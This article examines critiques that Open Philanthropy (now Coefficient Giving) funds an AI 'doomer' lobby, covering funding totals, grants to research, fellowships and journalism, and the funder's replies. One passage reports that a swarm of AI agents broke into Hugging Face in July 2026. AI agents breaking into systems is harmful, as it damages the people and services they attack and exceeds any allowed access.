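# Accelerationist and industry critiques of Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding

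## The funder, its critics and the argument between them

Open Philanthropy is a grantmaking organisation in San Francisco that mostly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It funds work on malaria, farm animals, housing and pandemics, and since 2015 it has also funded research on how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could go badly wrong and how to prevent that.

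Since 2023, some technology investors, writers and officials in Donald Trump's administration have argued that Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants sustain a lobby of "doomers", their dismissive word for people who warn that AI could wipe out humanity. They also argue that the laws this lobby wants would shield a few big AI companies from competition. Open Philanthropy replies that it pays for safeguards that companies have little reason to build and governments are slow to provide.

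### How the funder works

The organisation began as a joint project of GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, and Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give. According to GiveWell (2017), the project became independent in June 2017 and has its own staff, money and governing body. However, Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving and sits on GiveWell's board, and GiveWell's chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, sits on Coefficient Giving's board.

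For most of its history, Open Philanthropy's staff chose causes, looked for organisations to support and recommended grants, which Good Ventures funded. In Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), the communications director describes the team then as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures". The donors still made the final decisions. In 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from a handful of small areas that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and Open Philanthropy apologised to the grantees it had taken by surprise.

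Staff compare causes before committing money by asking how many individuals each problem affects and how badly, how much other donors already spend on it, and how much difference more money could make. This method has led the funder to support an unusual mix of causes. When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) estimated that its global health grants had saved more than 100,000 lives and that its campaigns against factory farming had improved the lives of over 3 billion animals. It helped pay for the late-stage trials of a malaria vaccine, and it was the first large funder of the American movement to loosen zoning rules so that cities can build more homes. It also says it "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety and security seven years before ChatGPT appeared.

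Open Philanthropy's founders and many of its early employees sympathised with effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, now keeps some distance from the label. In an interview published by the news site Semafor in September 2026, he said that the term carries "a lot of baggage" and that his organisation still pays for much of the movement's infrastructure (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

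The new name marked a change in whose money the staff handle. Outsiders had treated Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as the same organisation, and the leadership wanted other rich donors to see they could use its staff too. Its internal programmes became funds open to outside donors. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger reported that the organisation had directed more than $1 billion in 2025, of which over $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures. Moskovitz and Tuna therefore still supplied about four-fifths of the money. The relaunch also replaced the single database of grants with separate lists of featured grants for each fund, which probably makes it harder for outsiders to add up the total.

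Published figures for the funder's lifetime giving differ. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported more than $4 billion since 2014 in its press release on the renaming. Ten months later, Smith put the total at $7 billion, with about $2 billion expected for all of 2026. Grants at that pace can hardly explain the gap, so the two totals may cover different things.

### Who the critics are

Marc Andreessen is a venture capitalist whose firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI companies. In October 2023 he posted the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* describes as a blend of free-market economics, Darwinism and Ayn Rand. Andreessen argued that AI will save lives, so any pause that costs lives AI could have saved "is a form of murder". He called for "accelerationism", or deliberately speeding up technology, and listed its enemies. The ones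 Axios mentions, including "tech ethics" and the United Nations' development goals, are ideas and programmes rather than funders. Axios also notes that early investors in AI, including Andreessen, stand to gain most from what the manifesto recommends.

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is an online movement that started in 2022 and was named as a retort to effective altruism. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, posted anonymously as "Beff Jezos" until a journalist identified him in 2023. In *Ep 76* of the podcast American Optimist, Lonsdale introduces him as a former leader of quantum deep learning at Google X who went on to start Extropic, which designs a new kind of computing hardware for AI. Verdon therefore has a commercial interest in a market with many AI developers.

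In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, from December 2023, Verdon argues that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for the harm it does. He says customers will then refuse unreliable products, and the market will select for safe ones faster than any regulator could. He thinks "the incumbents" write heavy regulation for their own benefit. He fears that a cartel of large companies and government will jointly control AI, and to prevent this he wants to keep open models, which anyone can download and run, close behind the leading ones.

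Verdon told Fridman that effective altruism began as a healthy community of engineers and intellectuals, then formed organisations, began "routing capital" and gained influence over governments and AI companies. He said it became "the perfect cover to acquire tons of power, and capital". In that passage he names Anthropic and OpenAI, whose board had dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive a few weeks earlier. He does not name Open Philanthropy. His complaint applies to the funder only as part of the movement, and someone else supplied the grant records.

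That was largely Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who wrote a book on the backlash against technology companies and publishes the newsletter "AI Panic". Her published biography mentions no investments; her stake in the argument is that her work rests on this thesis. At the turn of 2024, in Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, she told readers to "follow the money" behind the year's warnings of extinction. She concluded that effective altruist donors, above all Open Philanthropy, had built a "well-oiled 'x-risk' machine". "X-risk" is short for existential risk, the danger that something kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

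Her research reached the White House through David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, who had been an early executive at PayPal and founded the investment firm Craft Ventures. In November 2025, Sacks cited Weiss-Blatt and accused a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of spending $1 billion to turn Americans against AI, Roytburg (2025) reported in the Fortune article *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Open Philanthropy changed its name eight days after that article appeared, but its leadership had debated a new name since February and had shown it to staff in October, so the attack did not cause the change.

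### Four linked claims

The critics rarely set out their argument in full. Its strongest form has four parts:

1. The money behind AI safety is large and comes from very few donors.
2. That money built the field from the top down.
3. The organisations that receive it act together.
4. The rules they seek favour a few large firms.

Weiss-Blatt's count of the money had reached half a billion dollars by the start of 2024 and more than $1 billion by late 2025. Besides Moskovitz, she names Jaan Tallinn, who helped to build Skype; Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum; and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed exchange FTX, now in prison for fraud. The argument depends more on how concentrated the funding is than on its total. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a public statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside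 pandemics and nuclear war. According to her Techdirt essay, over 90% of the group's money came from Open Philanthropy. That dependence would make it hard for the group to risk falling out with its funder.

The other famous letter of 2023, however, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, came from the Future of Life Institute. In the same essay, Weiss-Blatt attributes nearly 90% of the institute's funds to Elon Musk, so by her own figures the best-known demand for a pause owed little to Open Philanthropy's money.

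Weiss-Blatt described the whole ecosystem as "top down" and not a grassroots movement. The funder concedes a good deal of this. Berger told Smith that organisations such as Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that might misbehave, "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". His letter describes a training programme, now called MATS, that received $250,000 in 2019, when it was a student side project with five fellows. It now takes around 100 at a time. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time on AI safety, some at the largest AI companies and in government institutes.

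Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that a risk does not become less serious because rich people believe in it. He is right, but the critics still have a narrower and better argument. A funder that thinks AI is dangerous will tend to support researchers who agree, and some of them go on to jobs in think tanks, companies and public bodies. Even if nobody lies or takes orders, an official who then asks for expert advice hears mostly from people who think AI is dangerous.

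Critics also charge that grantees act together, which is a stronger claim than that they share an outlook. They point to a Politico investigation that found fellows on Open Philanthropy salaries working in federal departments and congressional committees. They could also cite *lukeprog's quick takes*, a series of posts on a forum for effective altruists, in which lukeprog credits most concrete progress on the worst AI risks, including export controls on chips and the draft European code of practice for AI models, to dozens of people who worked "mostly behind-the-scenes for years". Adelstein, however, calls the landscape fragmented. Weiss-Blatt's own map includes hundreds of university labs, nonprofits and blogs, and similar language among them does not prove that anyone coordinates it. In his letter, Berger warns staff against treating grantees "almost like subcontractors", which one can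 read as a sign of restraint or of a real temptation to treat them that way.

The last step in the argument turns a complaint about influence into a charge of regulatory capture, in which rules meant to protect the public come to serve the firms they regulate. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can absorb the cost of licences, audits and legal liability, but a start-up may not be able to. Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, face a further difficulty because they cannot control what strangers do with their work. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, Weiss-Blatt wrote that effective altruists lobby for strict licensing, a clampdown on open models, and civil and criminal liability for developers. If the funding buys such rules, large incumbents benefit, whatever the donors intended.

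Some of these claims can be true while others are false. A rich donor could build a field whose members disagree about policy, and a tightly organised lobby could press for rules that hurt the biggest companies most. Evidence about the size of the grants is the easiest to collect, but it can't show whether either of these has happened.

### Zeal or profit

The critics also disagree about motive, more than their shared vocabulary suggests. In a June 2023 essay, Andreessen described both sincere "Baptists" and profiteering "bootleggers" who want the same law.

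Weiss-Blatt mostly describes people who sincerely believe in their cause. She alleges a "bait-and-switch" in which effective altruism's leaders cared about AI from the start and used poverty relief to draw in recruits. Her evidence is a long series of old forum posts. In 2013, for example, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that the other parts of the movement mattered to him only because they drew people into "the actual plot". The posts show that some prominent figures wanted to keep quiet about AI in public. They are much weaker evidence about Open Philanthropy, which made AI safety a priority area in 2016 and continued to fund malaria work. They are also hard to reconcile with a commercial motive, because most of them predate the AI boom.

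By September 2026 the commercial version of the criticism had grown louder. That month an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned, warning that the leading labs were gambling with people's lives. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) describes how the researcher Parker Thayer traced the early spread of Coxon's posts to accounts within the donors' networks and noted that Moskovitz and Tallinn both invest in Anthropic. Musk, who owns a competing AI company and had paid for much of the Future of Life Institute's work, agreed that the affair looked like a "psy op". Moskovitz and Tallinn say they invested in Anthropic to help steer a company that presented itself as a more careful alternative to OpenAI.

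Bass (2026) made this criticism most forcefully in a post on X. He calculates that Good Ventures' Anthropic shares rose from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about sixteen months later. He describes a loop in which Anthropic's success enlarges the foundation, which then funds METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, as well as groups that publicise AI risk. Public alarm, he argues, then makes regulation that suits Anthropic more likely. Even if his figures are right, the shares belong to a charitable foundation, so a higher price means larger grants and does not make Moskovitz personally richer. The possible conflict of interest Bass identifies therefore concerns influence and independence.

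Industry groups have since taken up the theme more broadly. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post article on a Bull Moose Project study that places Coefficient Giving at the centre of a tight network of donors. In the Post article, the director of Build American AI, a pro-industry group, complains that the "doomers" do not care if America falls behind. Critics on the left make a different complaint. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argues that talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid the harms that AI already does.

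### The funder's reply

When Fortune asked about Sacks's accusation, an Open Philanthropy spokesperson replied that technology and science have "drastically improved human well-being" and that much of the organisation's work rests on that belief. The spokesperson said that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also brings unprecedented risks, and that leaders in both parties share this view. The organisation supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage those risks. This reply addresses the charge of hostility to technology, but not the questions of coordination and of who benefits.

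Berger has given a fuller defence, which is part economic and part political. The economic argument, in Coefficient Giving's announcement of its new name, is that a company that advances AI collects the rewards at once, while the risks are distant, uncertain and fall largely on other people, so competition leads companies to spend too little on safety. He made the political argument in September 2026, when he told Smith that government will not move as fast as the technology and that "you don't necessarily want [the companies] regulating themselves". The United States, Britain and other countries have government AI safety institutes, but these have struggled to keep staff. Philanthropy can pay for the expertise before governments are ready to regulate.

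Smith raised Redwood with him as an example. Redwood received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside organisations to analyse the breach. The episode is decent evidence that the expertise is useful and that a frontier AI company did not have all of it in-house. It has no bearing on whether the laws other grantees favour are good.

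Berger also denied that his organisation is the "Anthropic Foundation" and said that it lacks the personal stakes others have in that rivalry. The suspicion will be hard to dispel. Smith calls Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to become one of the two main channels for the fortunes that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create. Berger answered that Anthropic's donors are individuals whose plans he cannot predict.

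Berger said that regulators could later hire the kind of specialists philanthropy trains. He sees this as a benefit because the state gets expertise it has failed to build. The critics object that this is how a private donor's view of AI enters government without a vote. Asked about shrimp welfare, another of his unusual causes, Berger argued that philanthropy should back ideas with a strong ethical case even when a majority would not vote for them. That defence works well for a vaccine trial but is weaker for grants that aim at legislation, because a law also binds the people who would have voted against it.

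## How much money there is and what it pays for

Weiss-Blatt's estimate of the money behind AI safety has grown almost sixfold, from half a billion dollars in December 2023 to $2.879 billion in October 2026. Much of the growth comes from the donors giving far more than they did, and some comes from changes in what she counts.

### Weiss-Blatt's count

Weiss-Blatt compiled the first total, published in Techdirt, from the websites of effective altruist organisations and two public collections of grant data, OpenBook and Vipul Naik's Donation List. She counted grants since 2014, most of which came from Open Philanthropy. The rest came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn finances; FTX's short-lived Future Fund; and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects. She included work on "reducing risks from advanced AI such as existential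 risks" and excluded work on fairness, privacy, disinformation and the labour market.

That rule closely follows the wording of *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a guide written to help researchers find grants. It works well for that purpose but less well for Weiss-Blatt's argument, because it sorts grants by subject and ignores whether the recipient lobbies, campaigns or expects AI to kill people. The guide includes, for example, a 2023 grant of $2.6 million to EleutherAI, a nonprofit best known for releasing open models. The grant was for studying what happens inside AI systems, which few people would call doomer lobbying.

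Weiss-Blatt put the total at "over $1 Billion" after adding money belonging to the Future of Life Institute (FLI). In a post on X, preserved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, she wrote that two earlier tallies, of $500 million and $883 million, had left out $665 million of the institute's money. Including it raised them to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. FLI received the $665 million as a gift of cryptocurrency in 2021. Adding it to grants that other funders had paid out mixes one organisation's income with other organisations' spending, so the combined figures are a poor measure of how much had been spent on AI risk by then.

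The October 2026 version has five parts:

| Funder | Weiss-Blatt's figure | Share of her total |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $2,034 million | 70.7% |
| Future of Life Institute network | $486.2 million | 16.9% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $216 million | 7.5% |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $112.4 million | 3.9% |
| Schmidt Sciences | $30 million | 1.0% |

More than $1 billion of this, about a third, is a projection for the whole of 2026. Without it, the total is at most $1.9 billion. The FLI entry also needs care because it covers a network of affiliated bodies. A transfer from one to another should not count as spending on AI safety until the second body pays the money to someone outside the network.

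Schmidt Sciences, funded by former Google head Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, is an odd member of the group. Most of its AI work aims at useful applications and faster progress, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*, a directory of donors. The bulletin lists $10 million of safety grants from it in 2025 and an estimated $20 million for 2026. Weiss-Blatt's figure of $30 million is exactly the sum of the two, so it may also include money that Schmidt Sciences had not yet given.

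Her five entries also leave out some large donors. The bulletin lists $350 million of expected AI safety giving in 2026 from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI. On the bulletin's figures, Coefficient supplied a little over 70% of the field's philanthropic money in 2025 and will supply about 56% in 2026. These shares are rough because some grants appear under two funders, but they still support the critics' claim that a handful of donors pay for most of the field. However, the field is becoming less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna, and the largest newcomer, the OpenAI Foundation, has its wealth in Anthropic's most direct competitor.

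### Coefficient's own figures

The funder, Coefficient Giving, reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding" in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Many of these commitments run for several years, so grantees will spend the money more slowly than the totals suggest.

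The funder's leadership did not foresee growth this fast. In Coefficient Giving's March 2026 letter, Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. According to the later post, giving accelerated because many experts now expect transformative AI sooner, and because the staff expect a wave of new donors and want organisations to be large enough to use their money.

Critics and defenders often quote a much smaller number, $336 million for 2017 to 2024. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* reached it by counting the AI safety grants in Open Philanthropy's public database, which made up about 12% of the $2.8 billion there. This count probably covers different grants from the funder's $168 million for 2024, which would otherwise be half of the eight-year total. The count was meant to capture research on advanced AI, while the funder's total includes courses,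 career support and other ways of bringing people into the field. The database was also incomplete. In Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025*, Berger explained that it generally omitted money from donors other than Good Ventures. Those other donors supplied about 15% of the funds the organisation raised or directed in 2024. The $336 million is therefore best read as a minimum.

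Weiss-Blatt attributes $2.034 billion to Coefficient. The $336 million, the $351 million for 2025 and the $1 billion expected in 2026 add up to roughly $1.7 billion, about $350 million less. Grants missing from the database and a wider definition of AI safety could plausibly account for the difference. Her figure is a reasonable estimate of what Coefficient will have committed by the end of 2026, but too high for what it had committed by October.

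It is unclear whether Coefficient's yearly totals include policy grants. Its description of the totals does not mention policy, but the same post gives Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, as an example of its growing AI grants, and Epoch does not fit neatly under technical safety or security. The bulletin's count for 2025 is $400 million across 226 grants, about $50 million more than Coefficient's own figure. That count is based on the funder's public lists, which do include policy grants. For example, Longterm Wiki's *Safe AI Forum* reproduces an entry for two grants, worth $1.17 million together, that support the forum's "work on AI policy". The $50 million difference might come from policy grants or from grants unrelated to AI, since one of the two lists covers other global catastrophes.

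### Where the grants go

Technical research receives the most money. In his March letter, Berger reported that the technical safety team's grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. If the yearly totals above include all of that team's grants, research accounted for about 60% of the increase between those two years.

The 2026 grants are bigger. Coefficient Giving approved its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that will work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Another $10 million will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute to draw leading mathematicians into safety work. Coefficient approved that grant 12 days after its first conversation with him. Critics who worry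 about scrutiny can fairly object to this speed, particularly as a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it.

Epoch measures how quickly AI is improving and studies its economic effects. It is harder to classify because companies that want fewer rules can use its data as easily as groups that want more. It will receive $68 million over three years, more than double the support it had in the previous four.

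Open Philanthropy also funds training. Besides MATS, the fellowship for new safety researchers, it has funded the Astra Fellowship, LASR Labs and ERA-AI, which pair newcomers with experienced researchers, and BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses. The team responsible for this work also pays for career coaching, fundraising and media production, so spending recorded as building the field's capacity can include both a machine learning course and a video about AI risk.

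Known policy grants are much smaller. The two to the Safe AI Forum together come to less than 1% of the Resolution grant. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* explains that staff were cautious because they could not tell whether achieving many possible policy goals would be good or bad for society in the long run. They therefore favoured research that might settle such questions, though they also funded advocacy for some goals they had come to support. By 2024 the policy team had opened a call for proposals in six areas, and its grants supported work on national policy, international coordination and how companies govern themselves.

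A small share of the budget can still buy a lot of influence. Alignment research needs expensive computing power and staff whom AI companies also want to hire, while a think tank needs a few analysts and an office, and a fellowship that places someone in a congressional office costs little more than a salary. Critics are right that comparing dollars alone understates the political side of the work. But if influence is cheap, the billion-dollar totals they cite are poor evidence of how much of it the funder has bought.

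David Sacks went further and called the whole sum "propaganda money". Roytburg reports that Sacks cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweigh its harms. The gap is real, but Sacks offered no evidence that grants caused it. Adelstein told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which Weiss-Blatt's inclusion rule mostly leaves out. If donors had spent $1 billion teaching Americans to fear extinction, it would probably rank higher among their worries.

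The grant records do not show exactly how much money goes to publicity. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety $4 million in April 2023, a month before the center released its statement on extinction, but the grant was for general support, which the center could divide as it liked between research and public campaigning. Journalism grants are also hard to classify, as is the $7.3 million that Kurzgesagt, which makes animated science videos on AI and many other subjects, received in three grants between 2021 and 2023. The largest known grants went to research, so Sacks's description is wrong for much of the money, but the records do not show whether publicity took 5% or 25% of the rest.

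### Who paid for the warnings of 2023

One of Weiss-Blatt's two specific claims about dependence in her Techdirt essay was that Elon Musk supplied nearly 90% of the Future of Life Institute's funds. This cannot be true of the institute's history up to that point. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* records a $10 million donation from Musk in 2015 and $665 million in cryptocurrency that arrived in 2021. Musk would have had to donate about $6 billion to account for nine-tenths of the total. The percentage may describe a single year or the institute's early income, but she did not say so. Her later billion-dollar total depends on the same 2021 cryptocurrency gift.

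Her other figure, that Open Philanthropy gave over 90% of the Center for AI Safety's funds, is harder to judge, and she did not name a year for it either. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay on conflicts of interest among groups that assess AI, reports that the center received nearly half its operating revenue from one source. If both figures cover the same period, one of them is wrong, even if that source was not Open Philanthropy, because the two shares would then add up to more than 100%. The $4 million grant shows that Open Philanthropy was an important donor when the statement came out, but Weiss-Blatt did not give enough evidence that the center depended on it almost entirely.

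### The "$43 billion machine"

The largest figure in this debate comes from *The $43 Billion Machine*, by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group. The executive summary describes a network of effective altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic that has "already deployed $5.9 billion" and publicly committed another $37.8 billion. It treats the two sums as one "pipeline" for left-wing causes, undisclosed political spending and AI regulation.

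Two-thirds of the $5.9 billion is Coefficient's lifetime giving, which Bull Moose puts at $3.9 billion. That is close to Coefficient's own total for all causes since 2014, so Bull Moose must have counted almost all of Coefficient's grants, including those for malaria nets, hen welfare and housing campaigns. Based on the figures above, roughly a fifth to a quarter of the $3.9 billion went to AI.

The other $37.8 billion, more than 85% of the headline number, consists of promises. Much of it depends on pledges by Anthropic's seven co-founders to give away 80% of their wealth, which is mostly in shares. Share prices can fall, and the pledges don't commit the money to AI safety groups. Coefficient Giving is increasing its spending because it expects new donors, but it concedes in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) that the money may never arrive.

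Bull Moose also reports $611 million in political donations, 99.8% of them to Democrats, and attributes $135 million of that to Moskovitz. This is the more serious part of its case, because a Republican official has good reason to ask whether a donor who gives only to the other party will fund neutral advice. But the donors it lists include Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and their political giving should not all be counted as spending on AI policy. The New York Post then presented the report's figures as evidence of spending by "doomers". *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the article deceptive, which is a fair description of how it presented the $43 billion.

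### AI's share of the giving

Open Philanthropy's staff have often answered such attacks by pointing out that AI is a minority of their work. AI safety made up about 12% of the grants in the organisation's database up to 2024. In 2025, AI received about a third of the total, $351 million out of just over $1 billion.

AI's share of Coefficient's giving in 2026 depends on how the money is counted. Smith reported that the funder was on track to give away $2 billion, and over $1 billion for AI would be at least half of that. But in July Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. Those two sums alone would use up the $2 billion and leave nothing for farm animals, housing, science or biosecurity, which had received more than $150 million by the time of the post on AI spending.

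The discrepancy is most likely due to the difference between money promised and money granted. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, reported on 30 November that Coefficient had so far funded $373.4 million of GiveWell's recommended grants that year. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) had predicted that grants from all its donors would approach or pass $1 billion in 2026, so GiveWell was never likely to use Coefficient's whole commitment by December. With only the GiveWell grants made by 30 November included, AI, biosecurity and GiveWell total about $1.5 billion, which leaves almost $500 million of the $2 billion for everything else and makes AI's share about half. With the full GiveWell commitment included, the three total at least $2.15 billion and AI's share falls below half.

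The old reply therefore still holds for 2026 if one counts the full GiveWell commitment, though no longer by a wide margin. It does not address the psychologist Steven Pinker's 2023 objection that the half-billion dollars in Weiss-Blatt's first count could have saved 100,000 lives if donors had spent it on malaria. At the same $5,000 a life, Coefficient's AI commitments for 2026 could save 200,000 if spent on malaria instead. Whether AI safety is worth that much depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much the grants reduce the danger, and grants data cannot establish either.

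AI may soon be a clear minority of Coefficient's giving again. In July Coefficient called its larger gift to GiveWell a "one-off surge", but four months later it promised another $3.5 billion: $1.5 billion in 2027 for GiveWell's usual grants and $2 billion over 2027 and 2028 for malaria. If Coefficient splits the malaria money evenly, GiveWell will get $2.5 billion from it in 2027. The AI budget would have to more than double to match that.

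## Whether the grantees act as one lobby

Most of the grants are public, so nobody disputes that many AI safety groups share a funder. Calling them a lobby implies that they share beliefs, campaign together or take direction from the funder, and each claim needs its own evidence. Published work and hiring criteria can show shared beliefs. Joint letters or pooled staff would show a joint campaign. To show that the funder directs the groups, critics would need to find instructions from it, grants that require a policy position, or cases in which grantees lost funding after dissenting.

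US tax law defines lobbying narrowly, as urging legislators or their staff to support or oppose specific legislation, or asking the public to do so. Charities may do a limited amount, and many choose a formula that caps their lobbying spending at 20% of a small budget and never more than $1 million a year. Private foundations such as Good Ventures face heavy taxes if they lobby or earmark grants for lobbying, but they may give general support to a charity that spends part of its budget on it. A full and fair study of a policy does not count as lobbying, even if it takes a side. Training, journalism and most research therefore fall outside the definition, although they can influence a law a great deal, and critics usually mean this wider influence when they speak of lobbying.

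### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023, Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money passed through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy "effectively created" in 2022, when it set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. A 1970 federal law lets nonprofits pay such salaries.

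Horizon placed fellows in influential offices. Three senators who led on AI for Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for AI developers, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Others worked in the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and for two congressional committees, one of which later hired its fellow full-time. Photographs from a closed Senate meeting with technology executives showed at least two fellows.

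Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues where their funders have specific policy interests. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board that oversees congressional ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursues no policy goals, does not choose the offices where fellows work and does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. Open Philanthropy said it took no active part in selecting or placing fellows. Both pointed out that other organisations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for congressional fellows.

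An Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the fellowship would consider people who "share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but it also welcomed "ideological diversity" and did not require any particular worldview. This preference is mild, but it probably affected who applied. The complaint about disclosure is stronger, because Zwetsloot would not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy, and Open Philanthropy would not say how much it had given since the first grant. Politico found no case in which the funder told a fellow what to write.

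Good Ventures was still supporting Horizon's fellowship programme in late 2024. At that time Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy work, cited its fellows as grantees who regularly work with Republicans. He expected more such work after the Republican election victories.

Politico's evidence about think tanks comes closer to what most people would call lobbying. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave the RAND Corporation $5.5 million for research on AI risk. That month Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, emailed members of a philanthropic network a detailed plan for licensing AI and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. He asked the recipients to keep it "off the public internet". RAND responded that the plan was unfinished and that funders cannot influence its conclusions. The timing suggests that the grant may have influenced the plan,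 but Alstott may well have wanted licensing before the grant arrived.

Evidence of shared beliefs is easier to find. For *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators* (October 2026), a writer at the liberal news site Talking Points Memo followed the footnotes of a recent RAND report on AI and found that they led "overwhelmingly" to Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Toby Ord and the institutes around them. The writer thought the report's proposals were sensible but did not know whom to trust for an independent account of the danger, which is also a problem for a congressional aide who reads RAND for a second opinion.

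### Paying for journalism

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays early-career reporters to cover AI inside established newsrooms. It has received $26 million since 2022, according to its entry in Manifund's database of public grant records (*Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*). Coefficient gave 89% of that and Jaan Tallinn 8%. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, October 2026) reported that the center would spend $10 million on AI coverage by the end of 2027. The first grant, of $480,000, goes to an NPR video podcast by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, and NPR will get another $250,000 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*).

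The arrangement became controversial when a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. OpenAI complained to NBC that the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story, helped to fund Tarbell, and NBC added a disclosure. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, found that Time had hosted four fellows and that Bloomberg, The Verge and the Los Angeles Times had also hosted fellows. The institute was a minor donor to Tarbell, with a recorded grant of $150,000, less than 1% of the total.

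Tarbell's director says the center never directs coverage, and people at several host newsrooms told Tani that their own editors supervise the fellows. Some of the fellows' stories have been positive about AI or critical of Anthropic. Tani still thought editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by an organisation with a point of view.

The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile article about Tarbell's separate grants for individual stories, makes a better argument than the one about orders. It concedes that there is no known memo instructing reporters what to write. But Tarbell chooses which proposals to pay for, at an average of more than $7,600 an article, and its staff decide when the judges disagree, so it can influence coverage without editing it. This argument gets some support from the original purpose of the money, because Open Philanthropy filed its recommended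 $575,000 grant for the fellowship under building the community of people focused on global catastrophic risks.

AI companies pay for journalism too. Tofel (2026), in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, calculates that OpenAI has given American newsrooms $25 million in cash in the last few years, almost as much as Tarbell has received in total. Tarbell's funding is more worrying in one respect, because all of it supports coverage of the subject its main donor cares about.

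### Did donors teach Americans to distrust AI?

David Sacks bases his claim that donors turned Americans against AI on the gap between American and Chinese polling. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) compared five surveys and found that result in each. But *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (Ipsos, 2026), a survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. A donor campaign aimed at Washington does not explain well why Europeans are also more nervous than Latin Americans.

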